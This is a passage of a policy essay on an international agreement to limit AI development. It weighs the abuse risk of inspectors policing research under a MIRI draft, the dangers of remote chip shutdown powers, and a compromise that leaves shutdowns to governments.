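The risk of abuse grows with the scope of the agreement. Inspectors who count chips need to know little about anyone's work or opinions. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also interview researchers and watch for forbidden ideas, and an authoritarian government could use that as an excuse to harass scientists it disliked. The draft says its research restrictions should be as narrow as possible, but a government intent on abuse would interpret them broadly.

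Powers to switch off chips need particular care. A body that could disable data centres remotely might stop a dangerous training run within minutes. A political decision or a hack could also shut down a country's hospitals and banks if they used the same machines. Members could require several governments to approve any shutdown, but then any one of them could block it, which brings back the problem of the veto.

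A sensible compromise would let the body count, inspect and report, and leave shutdowns and sanctions to governments. Enforcement would be slower, which is acceptable for most of the promises in the table. For a training limit, the members might make an exception and let inspectors halt a suspicious run for a few days while governments decided what to do.
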